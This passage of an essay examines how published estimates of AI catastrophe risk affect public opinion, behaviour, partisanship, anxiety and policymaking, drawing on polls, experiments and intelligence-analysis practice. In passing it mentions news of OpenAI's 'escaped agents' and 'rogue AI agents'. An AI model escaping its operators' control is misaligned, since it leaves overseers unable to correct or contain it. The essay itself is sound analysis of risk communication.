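Most of these studies measure only what people believe or say they would do. A much larger project suggests that this is a serious gap. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI chatbots tried to change attitudes and behaviour. Participants could sign real petitions and give real money to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with larger effects on attitudes also had larger effects on behaviour. The strategy that changed attitudes most was less effective at producing action than each of the eight strategies designed for that purpose.

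That study tested persuasion by AI, not messages about AI risk, and a conversation is a stronger treatment than a headline. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that a message that raises people's p(doom) will get them to join a campaign's mailing list, or that a message has failed if it doesn't change their p(doom).

Two experiments on more ordinary worries about AI also found that beliefs and behaviour did not change together. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, some of 993 respondents received information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools erode children's quantitative skills. The information changed the average view of the tools' effect on these skills from positive to negative, but demand for the tools hardly changed. Support for collective restrictions rose. A parent might reasonably want a rule for every child but not want her own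 to be the only one without AI. Individuals can't protect themselves from extinction, so support for collective rules may likewise be a better measure of response to extinction warnings than changes in personal habits.

In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave employers information about the automation of white-collar occupations, then checked whether they advertised jobs over the following months. They found no effect and concluded that the data exclude "even moderate effects". That conclusion seems too strong, because only 1.3% of employers would normally post a vacancy and the interval around the effect runs from −0.19 to +0.50 percentage points. The share posting vacancies could therefore have risen by more than a third. Real behaviour is often rare, so a study needs a very large sample to detect a change in it.

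### The experiment nobody seems to have run

These studies show that reading about AI catastrophe can make people rate the danger higher, at least for the next few minutes, without reliably making them care less about present harms. They don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it leads to action. Menon and Zhang randomised a forecast, but it gave a date for job losses. The missing experiment would give people the same estimate of AI catastrophe in several formats and record what they do.

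Hubinger's figure, rounded to 10%, would be a natural choice for an experiment. Five groups could read the same short news story with the risk given as "10%", as "1 in 10", as "unlikely", as "10%" with a sentence explaining that it is one person's judgement, or with no estimate at all. A sixth group would read about something else. Everyone would then say what the researcher had predicted, how likely they themselves thought it was, and whether they thought anything could be done. They could also sign a real petition for stricter AI rules, sign one against them, or do neither. Offering both petitions would help distinguish people whom the story had persuaded from people who sign whatever a survey offers them.

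The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 5% of people who read the story without an estimate sign the petition for stricter rules, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The number needed in each group is:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

Six groups would need about 13,200 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues had.

The researchers should also ask for people's own estimates a week or more beforehand, so that the question is less likely to influence how they read the story. They could then see whether reading 10% alarms people who had estimated 1% and reassures people who had estimated 30%, as the odd result with the experts' 5% suggests it might. A few more groups could read 1% or 50% instead of 10%. If people sign at the same rate whichever number they read, the choice between "10%" and "1 in 10" probably matters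 much less than the story around it.

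## Behavioural side effects of publicised AI risk estimates

Most evidence about the side effects of publishing AI risk estimates will come from opinion polls until someone runs an experiment that varies the published number. Polls are observational, because pollsters don't control which news respondents have seen. There is also experimental evidence on fatalism, though it concerns climate change. There is little evidence on anxiety beyond anecdotes.

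### Belief without priority

Many people who think AI will probably end humanity do not treat it as a leading political issue. The American magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely and didn't name AI.

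These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and named AI as a top issue. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both estimates rough, but people who expected AI to end humanity seem to have been hardly more likely to rank it as a top issue.

Voters who didn't name AI as a top issue may still be worried about it, since they could name only two issues and may have put rent and healthcare first. A voter who expects extinction in two hundred years can also sensibly care more about next year's wages.

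Perhaps many of the 27% don't hold the belief very firmly. In an earlier poll by the research firm YouGov, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% gave that answer for nuclear weapons, 67% for a world war and 25% for an alien invasion. The people in that last group presumably don't plan their lives or votes around an alien invasion, so people who tell a pollster that extinction is "likely" may mean only that they can imagine it.

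Jain thinks danger from AI stays theoretical for voters until they see an effect on their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares AI to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

Some evidence for this comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports two surveys of largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But opponents of a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills, so this doesn't show that an AI disaster elsewhere would make people give extinction a higher priority.

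A pollster can make AI look like a higher priority by asking people to rate goals instead of ranking them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. This is compatible with the 6%, because respondents could call every goal very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

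### What the September polls can show

Several national polls followed the resignation and the "more than 10%" estimate of early September 2026. Politico's was among the first and surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

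In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Landymore (2026) reported this under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but Politico had asked about the size of the risk, and someone can think a risk is moderate without being terrified. "Now" also implies an increase, which a single poll can't show. The word "could" is as ambiguous in the poll as it was in Hubinger's post, so some of the 17% may have meant only that AI will be *able* to destroy humanity.

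Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Politico's figure two weeks earlier was 63%, but the difference does not show that fear grew by ten points. A person who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might call the risk small and still be concerned about it, because the outcome would be so bad.

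The polls also seem to disagree about whether Americans want to halt AI development:

| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute (2025), October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Politico, mid-September 2026 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or keep developing it for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
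| Quinnipiac, late September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

The different answer choices probably explain most of the apparent halving in support for a pause during a year of increasingly alarming news. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as an option, and many people who would have supported a pause in the other polls probably chose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, which is another reason not to treat its figure as a baseline.

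### Has concern risen?

Pollsters have to ask the same question more than once to measure a change in opinion, and few have done so for AI. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* calls comparable long-run data on opinion about AI rare, and *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of good tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

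YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). That November, the figure was 43% of 1,989 adults. In late 2024, it was 36% of 1,110 adults in a survey with almost the same wording, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, though that survey may have been run by a different pollster. Public concern therefore seems to have fallen over those twenty months, even though prominent researchers and company leaders repeatedly warned of extinction. It might have fallen further without their warnings.

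Other repeated questions are about AI in general:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup (2026)) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years (Annenberg) | 42%, February–March 2026 | 39%, June–July 2026 |
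| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, February–March 2026 | 68%, June–July 2026 |

Quinnipiac's is the only question in the table asked both before and after the September warnings, assuming Gallup's 2026 survey came earlier in the year. Over the six months between its two polls, the share expecting more harm fell by two points, which chance could easily explain, and the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in opinion about AI. But it is weak evidence about fear of extinction, because someone could start to worry about humanity's survival while still finding AI useful for writing emails.

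Annenberg's two surveys are a good model for measuring the effect of future warnings. Because 1,241 people took part in both, the researchers could see how individuals' answers changed. These people's answers about AI's effect on the country correlated at only 0.64 between surveys, although the average hardly changed. Evidently, many people had become more positive and many more negative, so interviews with a few of them could have suggested that fear was rising or that it was falling. Surveying the same panel again after September would have given a useful comparison if the survey had included a question about extinction.

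### Why nobody can isolate the September effect

Even a clear rise in concern in September 2026 would be difficult to attribute to a published probability, because some measures had already been rising. In December 2025, Fox News found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Comparing September 2026 with the year before would therefore attribute to the warnings a trend that began before them.

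People also heard a lot of other AI news at the time. Within about a week of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate in slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it. Journalists were still reporting on OpenAI's escaped agents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had also become a prominent subject in the midterm election campaigns. Quinnipiac introduced its results by referring to warnings about rogue AI agents and did not mention anyone's probability estimate.

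A pollster who was interviewing people on 8 September could compare those who answered just before the resignation with those who answered just after it. If the two groups were otherwise similar, the difference would give a fair estimate of the effect of that week's news, though it would combine the effects of the resignation, the number and the politicians' reactions. To separate these, researchers would have to control who saw the number.

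### A widening political gap

More worryingly, warnings about AI could turn extinction risk into a partisan issue. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

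Almost all of the change in concern came from liberals. If warnings had caused a backlash on the right, conservative concern should have fallen, but it changed by only one point. The warnings may have persuaded liberals without affecting conservatives. But liberals have had other reasons to turn against AI, including a Republican president who promotes it. YouGov's comparison covers three years, so it can't show which of these reasons mattered or whether the gap between liberals and conservatives opened before September 2026.

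Other polls also find differences between the parties, but their size varies with the question:

| Question | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 points |
| Development should pause (Politico) | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 points |
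| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% of Democrats | 58% of Republicans | 22 points |

The partisan gap is smaller on whether the danger exists than on how to respond. In Landymore's account of the Politico poll, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to be "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if people agree about a danger but disagree about regulation in general. A politician who wants support from both parties should therefore probably talk about the risk before a specific remedy.

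Majorities of both parties gave the same answer to the last question, although the parties differed by 22 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that opposition to local data centres grew in both parties between its two surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. So at least one dispute about AI became slightly less partisan in 2026 while opinion on it was changing quickly.

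The study by Clearer Thinking, a group that researches psychology and decision-making, found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI. Its overall score combined 16 concerns, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so it could easily hide a partisan split over extinction. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more and 39% trust neither. Many voters therefore still have no party to follow on AI, but this could change quickly if one party adopts the warnings.

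The evidence on political division is observational. It shows a wider gap between liberals and conservatives, but not that published estimates widened it. An experiment could test this by attributing the same estimate to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or an AI researcher.

### Suspicion of the people giving the warning

When a company warns about its own product, people may suspect it of advertising how powerful the product is. In the Politico poll, 26% thought that AI leaders' warnings about human deaths were marketing, while about half thought they were sincere. Landymore calls the sceptics a loud minority, which is a fair description given these results.

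It may seem surprising that so many people accept the warnings as sincere, since most Americans have little trust in the people who give them. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had not so much, which makes 74% in total. If both polls are roughly right about the same population, at least 48% of Americans distrust these leaders but do not dismiss their warnings as marketing. (At most 26% of people can be in the marketing group, which leaves 48 of the 74 points.)

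People might distrust company leaders because they believe the warnings. Someone who believes that a chief executive sincerely thinks AI has a serious chance of killing everyone, and then sees that executive keep building it, has good reason for distrust. A low trust score is therefore not evidence that a warning has failed to persuade.

Distrust of AI companies was also widespread before September. In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of adults thought AI companies were encouraging AI use to gain more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71% also thought the companies were trying to advance science and medicine. People can evidently see both good and bad motives in AI companies, so a survey question that makes them choose between sincerity and marketing will miss those who suspect both.

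For this reason, it matters who delivers an estimate. The Engagious focus groups, in which company leaders' warnings left conservatives unmoved, are only weak evidence of this. A stronger test would give people the same 10% estimate from a company's chief executive, an employee who has resigned and a university researcher with no stake in the industry, and would measure belief in the estimate separately from trust in the speaker.

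Governments can also respond to a warning by resisting it. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. His response shows why an estimate alone may not slow a race, since a government that accepts a 10% risk may still conclude that it would be worse for a rival to build the same technology first. It doesn't show that the warnings strengthened his position, because this is one case and he already favoured rapid development before September. The companies' immediate public reaction in September was a call to slow down together, but an essay and two endorsements are thin evidence that they will race less.

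### Fatalism and the climate experiment

A person who hears that AI will probably kill everyone may conclude that there's no point in trying to prevent it. In the model of political action set out earlier, her perceived efficacy has fallen by more than her perceived risk has risen.

Landymore describes the 17% who were "almost certain" as fatalistic, but someone can think disaster almost certain on the present course and still campaign hard to change it. Politico could test for fatalism with data it already has, by comparing support for a pause among the 17% with support among the 20% who see only a "significant" risk. Lower support among the 17% could mean that some of them have given up, while higher support would probably mean that Landymore's label is wrong.

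The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that people can expect an outcome and still want to control it. Americans tended to see the development of advanced AI as inevitable, but nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. However, fatalism should have its greatest effect on actions that take effort, and supporting a policy in a survey takes none.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to a control group or one of 11 short interventions, one of which presented alarming facts about the effects of climate change in the style of gloomy news reports. They then measured people's beliefs, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could do a tedious number-checking task, and the more of it they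 completed, the more trees the researchers paid to have planted.

Of the 11 interventions, the gloomy message increased willingness to share information the most, by about 12%. But people who had read it did less of the tree-planting task, the only outcome that took work, than the control group did. A campaigner who looked only at sharing would have chosen this message as the best.

Fatalism is one explanation for the reduced effort. People who had agreed to share a post may also have felt they had already done their part. A third possibility is tiredness, since several of the other interventions also reduced effort on the task and none increased it. If the main cause was the time and attention the interventions took, the gloomy content may have contributed little.

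The result is good evidence that sharing and effort can move in opposite directions, and this probably holds for AI too. The Hackenburg study of AI chatbots found a similar mismatch between changing attitudes and prompting action. Other parts of the result may not transfer:

- **The message contained no probability.** It described harm from climate change, much of which is already happening. An estimate of 10% leaves a 90% chance of survival, which might make people less fatalistic than a list of disasters does.
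- **Planting a tree is a small action with a definite result.** Someone worried about AI has no equivalent and depends much more on companies and governments. For AI, sharing a warning may itself be one of the more useful things an ordinary person can do.
- **People had known about climate change for decades.** The effects of the interventions depended on what they already believed, and most people have much less settled views about extinction from AI.
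- **The researchers measured everything in one session.** A reader who feels hopeless immediately after an alarming article may join a campaign a month later, or may have forgotten the article by then.

Roniger's experiment on AI articles is closer to the subject, but it measured only intentions, which the frightening article slightly *raised*. A cheap follow-up could repeat the study and measure behaviour by adding a dull task that participants can do to raise money for AI safety research.

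### Anxiety and life decisions

Reports of anxiety about AI come mostly from therapists. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, quotes Candice Thompson, a Silicon Valley therapist who told The New York Times that she now regularly discusses fears about AI, including with clients who do not work in technology. Thompson said she had never seen "an existential threat like this". Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread".

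This anecdotal evidence shows that some people are distressed about AI, but not how many, or whether the number is growing. Therapists see people who have sought help, and a practice in Silicon Valley will have many clients whose jobs depend on AI. Coleman predicts that cases will rise "exponentially", but two therapists' impressions aren't enough to estimate a growth rate.

It is also unclear how much of this anxiety is about extinction. Wilkes describes a worry about whether new technology will increase opportunities or threaten human thriving, which could include losing a career. In Annenberg's February–March 2026 survey, 29% of adults were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, or about four in ten once the 30% who weren't working are excluded. To find out whether published risk estimates were hurting clients, a therapist would have to ask them what they feared and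 where they had heard about it.

Polls about feelings cannot fill this gap, because they measure something much milder than distress. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans felt concerned about advances in AI and 54% felt cautious. The Rutgers University survey found that half were worried, as were 48% of daily AI users. Most of these people were presumably not distressed. A better study would give the same people a standard anxiety questionnaire before and after a widely reported warning, and include a question about extinction.

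Distress can be an undistorted response to a risk estimate. Someone who understands a 10% estimate, believes it and feels frightened is reacting to what the forecaster said. The harm is more clearly avoidable when a mistake in the presentation causes the fear, as when readers wrongly think Coxon gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

Fear of extinction could also affect how people save, what they study and whether they have children. An anecdote about someone who stopped paying into a pension proves little, because people stop for many reasons. But simple arithmetic gives some idea of how large a reasonable response would be. Suppose a 40-year-old accepts a 10% risk of extinction per decade and expects it to stay the same. Her chance of surviving that risk until she is 70 is:

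0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

On these assumptions, there is a 27% chance that AI will prevent her from using the money. That is a reason to save somewhat less, but someone who empties her pension is behaving as if extinction were nearly certain. She may have a good reason for doing so, or she may be treating a 10% chance as a certainty.

A person's other beliefs about AI could easily affect her saving more than an estimate of catastrophic risk does. Expecting AI to take her job in five years would give her a strong reason to save more, while expecting it to make everyone rich would give her a reason to save less that is unrelated to catastrophe. A researcher who found that people worried about AI save less than others would need to know what those people expected AI to do, and whether they already saved less before they heard about the risk.

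No calculation based on a risk estimate can give a right answer about whether to have children. Given a 10% chance of extinction, one person may think a 90% chance of a normal childhood is enough, while another finds the risk unbearable, and both may have understood the estimate correctly. To look for distortion, a researcher could ask people who say AI has affected their plans what probability they have in mind, by what date, and whose estimate it is. The respondents could then read the original wording and say whether it changes their decision.

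## Presenting estimates to policymakers

Unlike most newspaper readers, a minister who learns that someone puts the risk of human extinction at 10% may have to decide whether that is high enough to justify an expensive safety rule. She will probably read a summary by her staff, who can leave out the estimate's deadline or condition as easily as reporters did in September 2026. But she can also ask the forecaster what the number means, which few newspaper readers can do.

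Intelligence analysts have written for policymakers for decades. Like AI forecasters, they give subjective probabilities for events that will happen once or never, and officials have to act on those estimates.

### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered 65/35 in favour of an attack. This startled the other man, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him and found that they disagreed about the risk, with odds ranging from 20/80 to 80/20 in favour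 of an attack.

Policymakers can err in either direction. When the CIA asked analysts and policy readers to put numbers on common expressions of probability, the most frequent answer for "serious possibility" was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy readers. Only about half of each group came within ten points of its most frequent answer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". Kennedy thought this meant the odds were good, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues.

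Kent's solution was a chart giving each of five phrases a numerical range. He wanted to reserve the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. He also thought readers should see the chance that an event *would* happen, even when analysts thought it wouldn't, so a note explained that "unlikely" still meant about a one-in-four chance. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that he was giving ordinary language false precision.

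The US government eventually adopted something similar. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, sets out seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts who describe a probability in words have to use the listed terms. A risk of exactly 10% gets a different description on this scale, on Kent's and on the IPCC's:

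| Scale | Description of a 10% risk | Range for that term |
|---|---|---|
| Kent's chart | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| US intelligence standard | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| IPCC | Unlikely | Below 33% |

The US scale is badly suited to estimates of extinction risk. An analyst who thought AI had a 4% chance of killing everyone would have to call the risk "remote" or say there was "almost no chance" of it. The scale has no term for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, because it starts at 1%.

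It is also unclear how closely analysts follow the standard. A list of terms now routinely accompanies formal national estimates, according to a CIA-published review of the book *War and Chance*. But in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst reports that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the official framework. He proposes four ranges instead of seven, which would be easier to remember but would make the problem with small risks worse.

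### Likelihood and confidence

ODNI also requires analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the basis for that judgement. Anyone can say with high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst might also give a border war a 50% chance, but with low confidence because she has only one informant. A second informant could change her estimate a lot, whereas more research on the coin would not help. An official deciding whether to act now or investigate further therefore needs to know both the likelihood and the analyst's confidence.

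To avoid confusion, US intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rule followed complaints from senior officials, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff. The paper reports that the rule did not end the confusion. Agencies disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) also notes that analysts and decision makers struggle to define the word.

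The two judgements also depend on each other. The National Intelligence University gives the example of an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another, then adds that she has low confidence in this. Her statement makes no sense, since she would need strong evidence to be almost certain. An expert can coherently put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 10% with low confidence. An estimate of 0.01% with low confidence is harder to defend, because it means the expert is almost certain that the catastrophe won't happen. He could argue that disasters on this scale are extremely rare, but then he has some confidence in that argument.

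### Do numbers make officials reckless?

Many analysts avoid numbers because they fear making their estimates look more rigorous than they are. An official who reads "65%" may assume that someone measured it and act too readily. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this concern on 407 national security officials, mostly US military officers at about the rank of colonel.

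At the National War College, 208 officials read three invented proposals: a hostage rescue, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each proposal had a pessimistic, a neutral and an optimistic version. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the probabilities in words or in numbers. In the neutral version of the rescue, for example, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were at the site, and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could then bring them out alive. Participants rated their support for the proposed action and for waiting for more information, both on seven-point scales. Another 199 officials, at Air University, read only the neutral version of the rescue, and 1,458 Americans recruited online read all three proposals.

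If numbers create false rigour, people who saw them should have been keener to act or less interested in further information. Friedman and colleagues found neither:

| Participants | Proposal | Change in support when people saw numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Air University officials | Neutral rescue | −0.81 |
| War College officials | Neutral rescue | −0.92 |
| Online participants | Neutral rescue | −0.98 |
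| War College officials | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| Online participants | All three | −0.45 |

People who saw numbers were also more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words.

For the officials, the drop in support comes almost entirely from the neutral rescue. None of the other eight versions made a significant difference at the War College. Numbers may also have reduced support for the rescue because they described a worse plan. The researchers converted "unlikely", their term for the chance of harming civilians, to 35%. But they cite an earlier review in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The same review gives typical meanings of 69% for "likely" and 85% for "very likely". Participants who read the words in this way would have seen a better chance of success and less danger to civilians:

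| | Chance of bringing the hostages out alive | Chance of harming civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | 65% × 80% = 52% | 35% |
| Words, as people typically read them | 69% × 85% ≈ 59% | 16% |

It would be reasonable to support the second plan more than the first. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because the participants who read words saw all seven terms in order, which may have brought their interpretations closer to the researchers' numbers. Even as a partial explanation, it means the experiment can't show that numbers make officials cautious in general. A number could make an official *less* cautious if it corrects her reading of "very unlikely" from 15% to the 1% the forecaster meant.

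The experiment is better evidence against the simple fear that numbers make officials reckless. But every participant read that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that a bare "10%" in a ministerial briefing lacks. Also, none of the proposals involved a tiny chance of an enormous disaster.

Delaying an AI safety rule may leave a risk in place, unlike delaying a commando raid, which avoids one. If numbers make officials want more information before acting, a published p(doom) could slow regulation.

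Numbers did cause a problem when the War College officials made their own estimates. They answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who had to use percentages gave more extreme answers, and their average error score was 14% worse than that of officials who chose from seven phrases. Among the better-performing half of the participants, the format made no significant difference. Training may help the others. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved judgements in a study of 1,894 national security officials. Advisers who have to produce their own estimates of AI risk could try the same training, although they cannot get feedback on their extinction forecasts.

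### Belief and plausibility

An intelligence analyst can express doubt about the evidence with a word such as "low". In his brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn suggests expressing this doubt in numbers too. He recommends asking experts both for a probability and for the strength of the evidence on each side.

He explains the idea with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the *belief* in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put the probability of a star at 1/3.

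In general, belief is the weight of evidence that supports an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the weight that supports its opposite. Suppose an adviser judges that 5% of the weight supports an AI catastrophe, 60% supports no catastrophe, and 35% is uncommitted because nobody knows enough:

belief = 5%

plausibility = 100% − 60% = 40%

The width of the range from 5% to 40% equals the uncommitted weight. Belief would rise to 40% if further research turned all of that weight into evidence for catastrophe, and plausibility would fall to 5% if it all became evidence against.

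The adviser can turn these weights into a single probability, but the result depends on how she treats the uncommitted part. Lohn's formula leaves it out, which gives 5/(5 + 60), or about 8%. Splitting it equally between the two outcomes gives 22.5%. Two advisers who agree about the evidence could therefore report very different values of p(doom).

An official who wants to use this method has to ask two questions:

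- How strong is the evidence that the catastrophe will happen?
- How strong is the evidence that it won't?

Asking experts how they reached their estimates can reveal what they disagree about, which the percentages alone don't show. In one study that Lohn cites, a group worried about AI gave extinction by 2100 a 25% chance, and a group of sceptics gave it 0.1%. Lohn shows that, in principle, both groups could see equally strong evidence for extinction (a "belief" of 0.05%) and differ only over how much evidence there is against it. In that case, asking the worried group for more evidence of danger would be pointless, and an official should ask the sceptics why they feel so safe. Lohn doesn't think this describes the actual groups, whose arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for extinction.

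The method is less convincing when an analyst has to combine experts' estimates. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If both leave the rest of their belief uncommitted, the combined belief in catastrophe is 32%, because the method treats their estimates as independent evidence. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, the combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. Lohn recommends a different calculation for experts who have read the same evidence, which is probably the usual case with AI. He acknowledges that getting such different results from different techniques is an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on the probability, particularly when the experts conflict.

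Lohn expects that large plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy. That would be sensible if officials understood that 40% means "the evidence rules out only 60%". But in ordinary English, "40% plausible" sounds much like "a 40% chance", and a busy assistant could easily copy only the figure into a briefing. Lohn's brief doesn't test whether policymakers understand the terms.

A more practical objection is that a range from 5% to 40% may be too wide to help policymakers, though that depends on the decision they face.

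### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a precaution costs *C*, a disaster would cost *L*, and the precaution removes a fraction *f* of the risk. If the government simply wants to minimise its expected losses, the precaution is worth having when the risk without it, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > C / (*f* × L)

Suppose a safety rule costs £30 billion and removes two-thirds of the risk of an AI disaster that would cost £1 trillion. The rule is worth adopting if the probability of disaster is above 30/(⅔ × 1,000), or 4.5%. The adviser's whole range, from 5% to 40%, is above this threshold, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If the rule cost £100 billion, the threshold would be 15%, and the rule would be worth adopting at the top of the range but not at the bottom. The official would then have a good reason to pay for research that could narrow the range, or to look for a cheaper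 rule.

Staff can avoid a lot of argument by first calculating the threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. Two experts who put the risk at 1% and 10% will give the same advice on any precaution whose threshold is below 1% or above 10%.

This calculation works only if the estimate describes the risk *without* the precaution. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 6% without the £30 billion rule and 2% with it, and thinks there is a 75% chance that the government will adopt it. Her overall estimate is:

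0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%

An official who sees only the 3% will compare it with the 4.5% threshold and reject the rule. But the estimate is that low only because the expert expects the government to act. If the government rejects the rule, the risk is 6%, twice the figure in the briefing. Adopting the rule would reduce the risk to 2%, saving an expected £40 billion for a cost of £30 billion.

Hubinger stated no conditions for his estimate of "more than 10%", so a minister who wants to use it to judge a new safety law should first ask him to estimate the risk with and without that law. The paired estimates in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are closer to what she needs, but she would still have to get a pair for the law she is judging.

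Some of the inputs are at least as hard to estimate as the risk. If companies abroad ignore the rule and it removes only a third of the risk, the threshold doubles to 9%. The cost should include any benefits the rule delays, such as new medicines. No sum of money is a very convincing value for *L* in the case of extinction, but any reasonable one is so large that the threshold for most precautions will be far below 1%. The main question is then whether the precaution would work at all.

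### Likelihood in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest thing governments have to a shared scientific assessment of AI risk. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, but is meant to help officials with what it calls the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

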